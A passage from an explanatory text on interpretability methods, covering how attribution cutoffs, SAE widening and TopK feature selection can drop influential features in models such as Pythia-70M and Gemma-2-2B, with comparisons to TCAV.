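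Cutoffs can exclude components that together have a large influence. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M chooses a verb to match its subject in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…". They set a high cutoff, leaving 86 components, so that people could label each one by hand. When they fixed everything else at its average value, those 86 preserved only 21% of the model's preference for the right verb. The other 79% depended at least partly on the excluded components.

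Sarkar and Deka took 56 features that Marks and colleagues had identified for this task at one layer, and checked how many a gradient score would recover:

| Features kept | Recovered, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| top 1% | 24 |
| top 2% | 43 |
| top 5% | 55 |

The gradient ranked nearly all of them highly, but the stricter cutoffs excluded many. Marks and colleagues had also used gradients to find the 56, so this comparison can't reveal features that gradients miss altogether. Only 4% were recovered when the inputs were general text instead of sentences made for the task, so the choice of inputs can matter even more than the cutoff.

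### Do influential features fire often?

A feature that is active on 1% of inputs needs 100 times the effect per input to match the average of one that is always active. Sarkar and Deka tested whether the features above a cutoff are therefore mostly frequent ones, using 20 SAEs of four types. The overall rank correlation between how often a feature fires and whether its average attribution exceeds the cutoff was 0.24. They had predicted a correlation above 0.70 before the test.

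In three types of SAE (standard, gated and "p-anneal"), the correlation was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so rarer features were more likely to pass. Only TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features at each token, had a positive correlation, 0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to the selection rule, which ties how often a feature is active to how strong it is.

They call the features above the cutoff "causal", but the label comes from gradient attributions, not from interventions. The negative correlations suggest that many rare features have effects large enough to pass the cutoff even after averaging. The correlations don't show how many other rare features the cutoff dropped, and the rare feature in the table above would still fall below it.

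Widening an SAE can also push features below a fixed influence cutoff by splitting them. On Gemma-2-2B, widening the SAE from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features multiplied the number that ever fired by 15.6, but the number above a fixed cutoff by only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427. Sarkar and Deka conclude that a layer has a limited number of influential directions, but splitting could explain part of the gap. If a feature with an average effect of 0.08 splits into two with 0.04 each, both fall below a cutoff of 0.05, although their joint influence is unchanged. The number above the cutoff initially fell from 328 to 171 as the SAE grew to 65,536 features, and Sarkar and Deka suspect that splitting caused this drop.

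A fixed cutoff also doesn't suit every layer. The score a feature needed to be in the top 2% was 20 times lower at layer 23 than at layer 1, so a cutoff chosen at layer 1 would exclude almost every feature near the output. Neither problem affects TCAV's sign count, because the user's concept set defines one direction, which doesn't split, and dividing every sensitivity by 20 doesn't change its sign.

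### Features waiting just below the selection cutoff

TopK SAEs have their own cutoff. They compute a score for every feature, keep the $k$ largest positive scores as strengths, and set all other strengths to zero. A public TopK SAE for Pythia-70M keeps 16 of its 32,768 features at each token. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li (2026) studied how switching off a feature at one layer affects the features at the next.

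Suppose the SAE keeps two features, and the change at the earlier layer lowers B's score from 3.0 to 2.8:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Strength before | True strength after | Gradient prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

C takes B's place. The gradient misses this because C's strength has a slope of zero while C is below the cutoff.

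In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, switching off one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature strengths. In an SAE that keeps every feature with a positive score, rather than a fixed number of features, those that crossed zero accounted for only 5%.

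To fix this, Li uses the gradient to predict every feature's score, including those below the cutoff, and then selects features again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this cut the median error in the predicted strengths from 0.74 to 0.12, where predicting no change would give an error of 1.

Selecting the features again predicted them better but predicted the model's output worse. Li wrote the predicted strengths back into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in its preference for the right verb with the true change. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.285 logits when selecting again and 0.146 with the original selection. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations changes by more than the activations do, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. Li's test left out that change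 in error. A feature that enters the selection may therefore have little influence on the output, even though the gradient didn't predict that it would enter.

These jumps can't affect an ordinary TCAV score, which involves no SAE, but they could affect a CAV trained on TopK strengths. If a relevant feature stays just below the cutoff in most of the concept set, the classifier receives zeros for it in those examples, and the CAV will leave it out.
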